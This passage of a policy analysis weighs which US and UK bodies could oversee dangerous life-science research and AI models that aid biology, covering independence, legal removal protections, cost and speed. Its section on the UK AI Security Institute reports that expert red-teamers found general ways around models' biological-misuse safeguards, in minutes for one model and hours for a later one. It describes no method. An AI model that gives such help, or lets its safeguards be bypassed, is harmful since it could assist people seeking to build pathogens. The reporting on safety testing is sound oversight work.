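Without waiting for Congress, the U.S. Government used its July 2026 policy to tell federal funding agencies to establish a single independent third-party review body within 90 days, by 18 October 2026.

When an agency is considering a project that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher and a university review committee must first assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep it within the policy's limits. The new body then aims to review these documents and make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days in urgent cases. The funding agency makes the decision. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information.

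The body can also check applicants' statements that their work is not covered. Agencies must send it these statements, and each year it may audit up to 25 per cent of them, chosen at random. Snyder and colleagues report that an earlier review panel at HHS received only four projects between 2017 and 2024, and they found signs that laboratories were doing more work of this kind than the panel saw. Random audits should make it less likely that a project escapes review because nobody referred it.

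The policy calls for officials and experts in 13 fields:

- molecular biology, microbiology and clinical medicine
- biosafety, biosecurity, biodefence and the Select Agent rules
- cybersecurity
- the development of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines
- law enforcement and national security
- ethics
- public health policy, and preparedness for health and agricultural emergencies

Machine learning is not among the listed fields, although the body may add other relevant ones. A cybersecurity specialist could judge whether a laboratory had protected a model's files from theft, but would not necessarily know whether the model's predictions were accurate.

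The U.S. Government describes the body as "public-facing", but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced that the body exists. Agencies may still have met the deadline. The policy requires the body to provide its members' names but does not specify to whom. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) may also apply if the body includes experts from outside the government.

The policy never names the NSABB. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and consider new risks from technology, the kind of question the government used to send to the board. OSTP has to consult federal departments and agencies for this review, but it doesn't have to consult outside advisers.

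### How independent each body would be

| Body | From the funder | From the President | From industry | In choosing topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB today | Weak: NIH is its host | Weak: the Secretary can probably dismiss members | Moderate: members with a conflict step aside | Weak: an NIH officer approves its agendas |
| Life Sciences Research Security Board | Strong: agencies may not influence decisions on research they fund | Doubtful: courts may not uphold members' protection | Moderate: members may keep outside jobs with approval | Moderate: it can call in any federally funded life-science proposal |
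| Single agency | Strong: it would fund no high-risk research | Weak: it would report to the President | Unclear: it depends on the law creating it | Strong: it would have its own policy research office |
| Independent third-party review body | Weak: funding agencies set it up and can reject its advice | Weak: a later President could abolish it | Fairly strong: members must confirm they have no conflicts | Weak: it reviews what agencies send, apart from audits |

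The review body is less independent than its name suggests. Putting oversight fully outside the department that funds the research would take an act of Congress, as Reason (2025) pointed out before the policy came out. The body is still better than letting each agency judge its own projects, because an agency that ignored a recommendation would risk embarrassment when the annual report appeared.

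Independence from industry matters more for AI than it did for the research these designs were meant to control. Snyder and colleagues note that work on potential pandemic pathogens has few commercial applications, so most of the conflicts of interest were inside government and universities. In AI, companies own many of the models and most of the unpublished evidence about them, so even a body with no ties to NIH could have to rely on a developer's own account of what its model can do.

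### Can a statute protect the members?

A body that Congress creates is harder to abolish than one that rests on a White House policy, but its members may be no harder to remove. Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to guide the National Science Foundation, a leading funder of basic research. The law gave the board authority over the foundation, including approval of its budget, which was $9 billion in 2026. Board members served staggered six-year terms so that they would not all leave at once.

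On 24 April 2026, all 22 members of the National Science Board received an email saying their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The White House gave no reason. The dismissals left the board with no members, although the law creating it was still in force. President Trump had appointed several of the members in his first term, as FABBS's *National Science Board Dismissed* (2026) noted. Marvi Matos Rodriguez, one of those dismissed, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that six-year terms were supposed to let members do work that would "go beyond administrations".

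The Risky Research Review Act contains a stronger safeguard than fixed terms. The President could remove members of the new board only for causes such as neglect of duty, malfeasance or incapacity, and would have to report the grounds to Congress within 10 days. When the sponsors introduced the bill, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent still supported such protections.

The Court overruled that precedent on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding by six votes to three that Congress may not restrict the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The decision applied only to that commission, and on the same day the Court upheld similar protections against removal for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes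 the protections for dozens of other boards as precarious.

The Court's reasoning depends on whether an agency exercises executive power, which it does when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules. The new board would write regulations and decide whether a university could receive a grant, so its members would probably have no more protection from removal than the trade commissioners. The bill's supporters could reply that the board would bind federal agencies and not companies or universities, but that distinction is thin given those powers.

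The ruling may make it easier to protect members of an advisory board from dismissal than members of a more powerful one. The NSABB does not enforce any law, so Congress could plausibly give its members this protection, which their statute lacks. It is uncertain whether the protection would survive a legal challenge, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power.

Congress has other ways to limit a President's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring the Senate to confirm members, setting a quorum, or requiring more than a simple majority for decisions. The bill requires Senate confirmation for the executive director but is unclear about the other eight members, and that ambiguity could itself cause trouble. The Standing's *Trump fires all 22 members of the National Science Board* (2026) quotes NPR on whether the Constitution allows appointees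 whom the Senate has not confirmed to exercise the powers that Congress gave the dismissed board.

A quorum rule would prevent a President from running the new board with two or three loyal members, but it would also make an empty board more disruptive. Under the bill, no agency could fund high-risk research without the board's approval, so dismissing the members would stop all new funding for it except temporary awards in emergencies. A President who opposed the research might welcome that result. An empty NSABB would not stop any research, because no grant depends on its approval.

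### Reviewing projects and advising on policy

The Life Sciences Research Security Board and the independent third-party review body would mostly review individual projects, deciding or recommending whether a laboratory should receive federal money for a particular piece of work. The NSABB's 2024 charge was instead to give general advice on how scientists and developers should test, release and control a whole class of models.

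Suppose a company with no federal funding trains a genome model and discovers that the model can redesign a virus so that current vaccines no longer work against it. The company doesn't apply for a grant, so neither the board nor an independent body has a proposal to review. The company then puts the model online for anyone to download.

A year later, a university asks NIH for money to make one of the redesigned viruses. Both bodies would now have a proposal to examine, and either might well prevent the funding. But neither could tell the company to restrict the model, and by then many people would have copies of it. A privately funded laboratory could also make the same virus without asking either body. A single agency could regulate that laboratory, since its rules would apply regardless of funding, and it could regulate the company too if its rules covered models.

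Reviewers would still learn things that a policy adviser needs to know. After examining 20 proposals to make AI-designed organisms, they would know which tools biologists were using and which designs looked dangerous. Under the policy, each funding agency reports to OSTP and other White House officials every year on the projects reviewed and any changes it recommends to the process. OSTP could pass those reports to the NSABB with almost no extra work, and the board could use them to decide which kinds of model most needed guidance.

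Replacing the NSABB with either reviewing body would therefore leave most of the 2024 charge unanswered. For example, neither would have a reason to work out how a company should screen customers who want access to a biological design tool. The Life Sciences Research Security Board could report on problems it met in its reviews, but the bill gives it no general duty to advise on policy. The single agency could do this work, and Snyder and colleagues would give it the NSABB to help.

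### Cost, delay and capture

The bill would authorise $30 million a year for the new board through 2035, about 40 to 60 times the estimated cost of a minimal NSABB with AI expertise. Much of the money would pay for reviewing individual projects, which the NSABB does not do. Universities would also have costs. The July 2026 policy already requires them to evaluate all their life-science research, set up review committees and train researchers every year (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026).

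Snyder and colleagues reply that a single agency could reduce the burden by replacing overlapping rules with one set. They point to Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where oversight is more unified and, they say, life-science research is at least as productive as in the United States. The comparison makes it hard to argue that strict oversight ruins research, but it does not show that a merger would save money in the United States. The paper also finds little evidence on whether many existing safety requirements work, so a new agency could easily inherit rules whose burdens outweigh their benefits.

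Delay is a more serious objection for scientists whose work is already on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* states that flagged projects will stay suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body is in place. The suspension began in May 2025, so a late start for the body would prolong a wait that had lasted 17 months by the October deadline.

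Supporters of these designs can answer that few projects would need a full review. Snyder and colleagues calculate that even if 50 institutions each began a project on potential pandemic pathogens every year, those projects would make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the at least 58,000 research awards NIH makes annually. The bill also lets an agency temporarily fund urgent work if the board has not decided within 15 days.

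That answer is less convincing for the award notices the bill also requires. Agencies would have to notify the board of every life-science award, including harmless ones. NIH's awards alone would generate more than 2,300 notices a year for each of the 25 staff. They could read only a small share closely, and without a machine-learning specialist they might not recognise an unusual computational project.

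The remaining objection is capture, in which overseers come to share the outlook or interests of the people they oversee. Under the bill, six of the nine members would be life scientists, enough to outvote the security and biosafety experts. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (Redfield and Moffit, 2026) supports the bill and calls for a commission free of agency bias and private financial interests. The bill would treat a member's participation in high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest and have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, audit the board. Snyder and colleagues would separate the staff who help laboratories comply from those who enforce the rules, and publish as much of the authority's reasoning as security and privacy allow.

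These rules are sensible for research on viruses, but a strict ban on financial interests would exclude many of the people who understand AI models best. The bill's outside panel is a reasonable compromise. A scientist from an AI company could explain to the board how design tools work in general, without voting. The bill would bar that scientist from advising on any matter involving a real or perceived conflict, such as a grant to a university that planned to use the company's model.

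## Giving the task to other existing bodies

The government could leave the NSABB as it is and send its AI questions to existing organisations. Two government institutes, one American and one British, test AI models for biological risks. The White House, the National Academies and another HHS board already advise on biology or coordinate biology policy. Any of them could start on part of the 2024 charge without a new law. But the institutes that can examine unreleased AI models have no role in laboratory policy, and the other bodies have no regular access to the models.

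### CAISI

In autumn 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its job hardly changed. The Commerce Department had assigned CAISI to lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same duty with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre also helps to develop guidelines and voluntary standards.

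CAISI can test models that the NSABB could only read about. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Officials from other agencies can take part in the tests, which can be held in classified settings. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, but did not say how many concerned biology.

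This access suits the testing part of the 2024 charge, in which NIH asked both what a model can do and what it tends to do. A CAISI tester could try the same virology questions on a version without safeguards and on the version customers get. If the first gave much more dangerous answers, the safeguards would be the main thing keeping such answers from customers. If both gave poor answers, the model probably wouldn't be capable enough in virology to be dangerous, even without safeguards.

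CAISI has published little on biology. In late 2024 its predecessor and the British institute released joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI that included biology tasks. In January 2025 the predecessor added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse to its draft guidance for developers. CAISI's best-known public evaluations since then have been of Chinese models, and it may have stopped publishing even these. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, confirmed in November that publication had stopped. NIST's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt either came after that assessment or has exceptions.

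Officials can presumably still read the unpublished results, which may be enough to decide about a single model. It is not enough for advising universities and journals, because they would have to follow recommendations without being able to check the evidence.

The centre has also had trouble keeping leaders and hiring specialists. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. At a House hearing in July, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, although the think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15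 million. A bill before the House, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs closer to $100 million.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a legal basis would help protect the centre from political influence. This concern has become more pressing since then, as two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others expect the connection to bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. But political influence does more damage to a testing body than to a policy office, because few people have the access needed to repeat CAISI's tests and everyone else has to trust its results.

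Even a well-funded CAISI could not carry out the whole charge. It does not decide what NIH's grantees must do, and HHS is not among the five partners that NIST names in CAISI's mandate. Its agreements are with large companies. A university group that plans to publish a genome model has no such agreement, so CAISI would normally first see the model when everyone else did. It could then download and test the model, but too late to influence the release.

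### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute has more money than CAISI and has published more on biology. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press puts the budget ratio at eight to one. If Transformer used IFP's figure of $15 million for CAISI, both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reported that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026. The institute's chemical and biological team recruits people who know both machine learning and computational biology, and it values experience of handling viruses in a laboratory, whereas the NSABB has nobody with that combination.

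The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It also found that novices with access to a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus as novices with only the internet. This second result is closer to the large uplift that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks than to the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

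The institute also tests safeguards. In the same report, it compared two models released six months apart and measured how long its experts needed to find a general way around the protections against biological misuse. The time rose from about ten minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one. This is useful evidence for NIH's task on deployed models because it shows that a developer can make a safeguard much harder to defeat, although skilled testers still got past the better one within about a working day.

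Developers give the institute access voluntarily. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the institute had tested the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and had sent the company more than a dozen reports, some of which led to fixes. A company can act on a private report without waiting for a government to write a policy. But the public learns only what the company and the institute choose to release.

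The institute can't replace an American adviser. It answers to British ministers, who have no say over NIH's grants. It also doesn't set policy for British laboratories, where the Health and Safety Executive regulates work with dangerous pathogens. An American board could still use the institute's published results and methods free of charge, and ask its staff to explain them.

Britain is also creating a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit, with £100 million of public money. Its first projects will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution, mostly in computing credits and access to models. That support may help the lab develop better vaccines, but a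 lab funded this way would be poorly placed to judge whether those companies' models are safe to release.

### OSTP's interagency group

Under the July 2026 policy, OSTP is to convene a group whose remit is closer to AI-enabled biology than that of any other American body. It includes *in silico* research, with no condition on who funds the work. But as of early December 2026, OSTP does not appear to have published the group's membership or any findings.

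The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not cover groups that consist wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Congress wrote the act to control outsiders' influence on the government, and a meeting of officials from NIH and the Department of Energy involves no outsiders. Such a group needs no charter, public notice, open meetings or balanced membership. The Freedom of Information Act still applies to agencies' records, but its exemption for internal memos would let agencies withhold many of them.

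Suppose NIH learns on a Monday that one of its grantees has built a model that may predict how to make a virus resist vaccines. By Wednesday, the group could have an NIH virologist, a computing specialist from a national laboratory and an intelligence analyst looking at the predictions in a secure room. The NSABB would normally need about six weeks to arrange a closed session.

The drawback is that nobody outside the government would know the meeting had taken place. NIH would be there to explain a model it had funded, but no independent scientist would be present to question the explanation. Officials also speak for their departments, so an agency that wants to keep funding a line of research has a reason to play down the research's risks. The group would correct a technical mistake more easily than a mistake that suited all the agencies present.

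OSTP could invite outside experts without losing the exemption, as long as they did not help make decisions. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders bring a presidential group under FACA only if they have a vote or a veto. That ruling is relevant to the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump set up in October 2026. Its members are federal officials, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter lists David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants. If either has a vote, the task force may have to follow FACA's open-meeting rules.

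The task force deals with AI in general and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to report to the President. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists "biosecurity and dual-use applications" as one of the study's three subjects. The others are cybersecurity and the control of models, so a short study will have to cover biology along with two very large topics.

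NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force also plans a system for AI laboratories to warn the government about hacks, breaches and ways around their safeguards. This could give officials the evidence of actual misuse that an adviser on biology needs most, but it would help the NSABB only if someone passed the biological cases on to the board.

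PCAST has outside members, so FACA covers it. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's purpose as advising the President and recommending ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology. That wording emphasizes progress over safety, but it doesn't prevent the council from recommending precautions. Because the council advises the President, it has one legal advantage over the NSABB: FACA's one-year deadline for a response to Congress applies to its public reports.

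### Is the White House faster?

A group of White House officials may not produce policy sooner than an advisory committee, although speed is the usual argument for keeping the work there and officials can certainly meet sooner. Executive Order 14292 gave OSTP 120 days to replace the policy on risky research, and OSTP took 441. The order also allowed 90 days for new rules on screening synthetic DNA, and the White House issued them after 18 months, on 5 November 2026.

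The White House took about 14.5 months to replace the May 2024 policy without the NSABB. The fairest comparison is with the May 2024 policy itself, which came out 26 months after the government gave the board its expanded charge. The replacement took a little over half as long, but it had an easier start because officials could draw on the board's 2023 report and the policy they were replacing. The NSABB's part of the earlier process took 13 months, less than OSTP needed without the board. Removing the board would therefore save time mainly if agencies could also write policy faster, and there is no evidence of that in either of the White House's two recent policies.

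### The National Academies

The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the government under an 1863 congressional charter. They form a committee of experts for each study and disband it afterwards. The committee for their 2025 report on AI in the life sciences had a protein designer as co-chair and heard from AI researchers, so it drew on more of the necessary knowledge than the NSABB has had on any of its rosters.

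The committee focused on tools trained on biological data and gave much less attention to chatbots. It found that these tools could already help design simple biological structures, including toxins, but none could design an entirely new virus. The main obstacle was a shortage of datasets linking a virus's genetic sequence to traits such as how easily it spreads. AI had also done little to remove the need to make and test a design.

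Because data are scarce, the committee recommended an "if-then" approach to risk, in which the government watches for new datasets that could overcome the shortage and, if they appear, assesses what models trained on them can do. It also recommended investing in high-quality biological data and in AI for detecting outbreaks and developing countermeasures. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because the data that would help vaccine researchers could also be what a model needs to become dangerous.

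In September 2025, six months after the report came out, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design complete viral genomes, some of which produced working viruses. They had started from a known virus that infects bacteria, so they had not shown that AI could invent a human pathogen. But anyone relying on the report's finding about new viruses would have needed to check it again. The if-then advice lasted better because it described what officials should look for next. By then, the committee had finished its work, and none of its members had a continuing duty to revise the report.

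The Academies have their own section of FACA, which Congress added in 1997 after a court ruled that the act applied to their committees. Under that section, an agency may not use advice from a committee that it managed or controlled. The Academies must publish the names of proposed members and invite comments, avoid conflicts of interest or disclose any that they can't avoid, and open the meetings at which a committee gathers evidence. The members may deliberate in private, as long as the Academies publish a short summary afterwards.

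These rules would suit AI-enabled biology quite well. Members could discuss among themselves how someone might misuse a tool, whereas the NSABB must find a legal ground before it closes a meeting. Evidence from outsiders gets less protection. The Academies can withhold it only if it fits an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so dangerous test questions from a university group could be as hard to protect as at the NSABB.

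The committee heard its sponsors' charge in June 2024 and published its report nine months later, in March 2025, which is faster than any of the NSABB's completed policy studies. But President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023, so the government waited more than 16 months for it. An agency also has to agree on the question and pay for the work each time. The Academies would therefore be a good choice for a large question every few years, but not for updating a test every four months.

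### The National Biodefense Science Board

The National Biodefense Science Board is the closest substitute for the NSABB within HHS. Its remit covers biological threats whether or not they come from research, so it could examine whether a chatbot helps people with no laboratory or grant to make a pathogen. The NSABB has its weakest legal basis on that question. The biodefense board's reports must also go to the relevant committees of Congress, which could write the binding rules that no agency has the power to impose.

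Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. signed this board's current charter on 14 August 2026, according to ASPR's *National Biodefense Science Board Charter*. HHS estimates that the board needs 1.6 person-years of staff time, eight times the NSABB's figure. But the total cost is similar, at about $203,000 a year compared with $191,000 in the NSABB's 2024 charter. HHS pays the biodefence board's members only for travel, so most of the money goes to staff.

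Its membership would need some adjustment. Of the 13 seats, four go to industry, four to academia, and one each to a health professional, a consumer representative, a paediatric specialist and a public health official. The Secretary can fill the last seat freely. A machine-learning researcher could take that seat or an academic one, provided the Secretary counted the person among the country's leading "scientific, public health and medical experts". None of the industry seats obviously suits someone from a general AI company, though one would suit someone from a biotechnology firm that builds design tools.

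HHS had a chance to make such appointments when it was recruiting members in late 2026. In its call for applications, ASPR (2026) mentioned biotechnology and genetic engineering but not AI. The board does not appear to have published advice on AI models for biology.

The biodefence board's charter makes sensitive evidence hard to handle. A subcommittee needs the approval of the Secretary or the head of ASPR, and the full board must debate and approve the subcommittee's findings "during a public meeting" before they go to the department. The NSABB's charter, by contrast, lets the Secretary close the meeting at which members vote. The biodefence board also has no experience of writing rules for ordinary research laboratories, and advisers used to thinking about attacks could easily underestimate how much such rules would burden harmless projects.

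The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology is not a long-term option, because it is due to dissolve in December 2026. Congress created it to study how biotechnology affects national security. In its interim report, the commission proposed the independent AI risk group that Hopkins and colleagues supported. In its main report, published in April 2025, it recommended a White House office to coordinate biotechnology. The commission's staff would be good recruits for whichever body takes on the AI charge.

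### Dividing the work

| Body | Legal scope | Control of the agenda | Expertise | Speed | Sensitive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB | Oversight of biomedical research | NIH approves meetings and topics | Biology and biosafety, but no machine learning | 13 to 22 months for a policy study | Can close meetings on limited grounds; no access to models |
| CAISI | Security risks of AI models, but not laboratory policy | Commerce, with reported White House involvement | Testing AI models | Can test before release | Strong access, including classified tests, but has stopped publishing |
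| UK AI Security Institute | Risks of AI models, with no role in US policy | The British government | Testing AI models, with a biology team | Can test before release | Strong voluntary access; publishes some results |
| OSTP's interagency group | Monitoring AI and biology | OSTP | Whatever the agencies can supply | Can meet within days, but recent policies took 14 to 18 months | Can meet in secret; no outside check |
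| PCAST | All science and technology | The White House | Broad | Current study is part of a 120-day task | Same limits as the NSABB |
| National Academies | Any subject a sponsor funds | The sponsor sets the question but cannot control the committee | Chosen for each study | Nine months from hearing the charge | Can deliberate in private; no regular access to models |
| National Biodefense Science Board | Biological and other threats, whether or not they come from research | HHS can request extra meetings | Medicine, industry and public health | At least two meetings a year | Must approve subcommittee findings in public |

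No body in the table has both access to unreleased models and experience advising on laboratory policy, which is a good reason to divide the task. CAISI would measure what models can do, and a separate committee would advise NIH and other agencies on what their researchers should do about the results.

Testing models and advising on policy require different people and timetables. Testers have to start again whenever a developer releases an important model, and they need companies to trust them with unreleased systems. Policy advisers can work more slowly, but they need to understand how a grant condition would affect an honest laboratory, and they should be free to criticise both the companies and the agencies.

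The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how the division could work. Analysts at SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' transcripts and found that the language models had often given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The novices were therefore held back by bad advice as well as by their lack of practical skill. CAISI could check whether newer models make the same errors. If they made far fewer, the policy committee would have to decide whether NIH should repeat the trial or change its rules on the use of chatbots in funded laboratories. That decision would depend partly on how much the same improvement helps legitimate scientists, which a test of dangerous abilities can't measure.

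The main objection to this division is that choosing what to test is already a policy decision. If CAISI tested only chatbots, the committee could say little about design tools, however dangerous they had become. The committee should therefore be able to send CAISI questions, and CAISI should have to explain publicly why it declined any of them. CAISI's agreements are with companies, so they would not cover university tools. NIH could close this gap by requiring grantees to offer their riskiest models to CAISI for testing before release.

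An arrangement like this could start with a written agreement between Commerce and HHS. The agreement would have to guarantee the committee at least a publishable summary of each biological test, including the method and the main uncertainties. As long as CAISI does not share its results, the committee would do better to rely on the British institute's published work and on outside reviewers.
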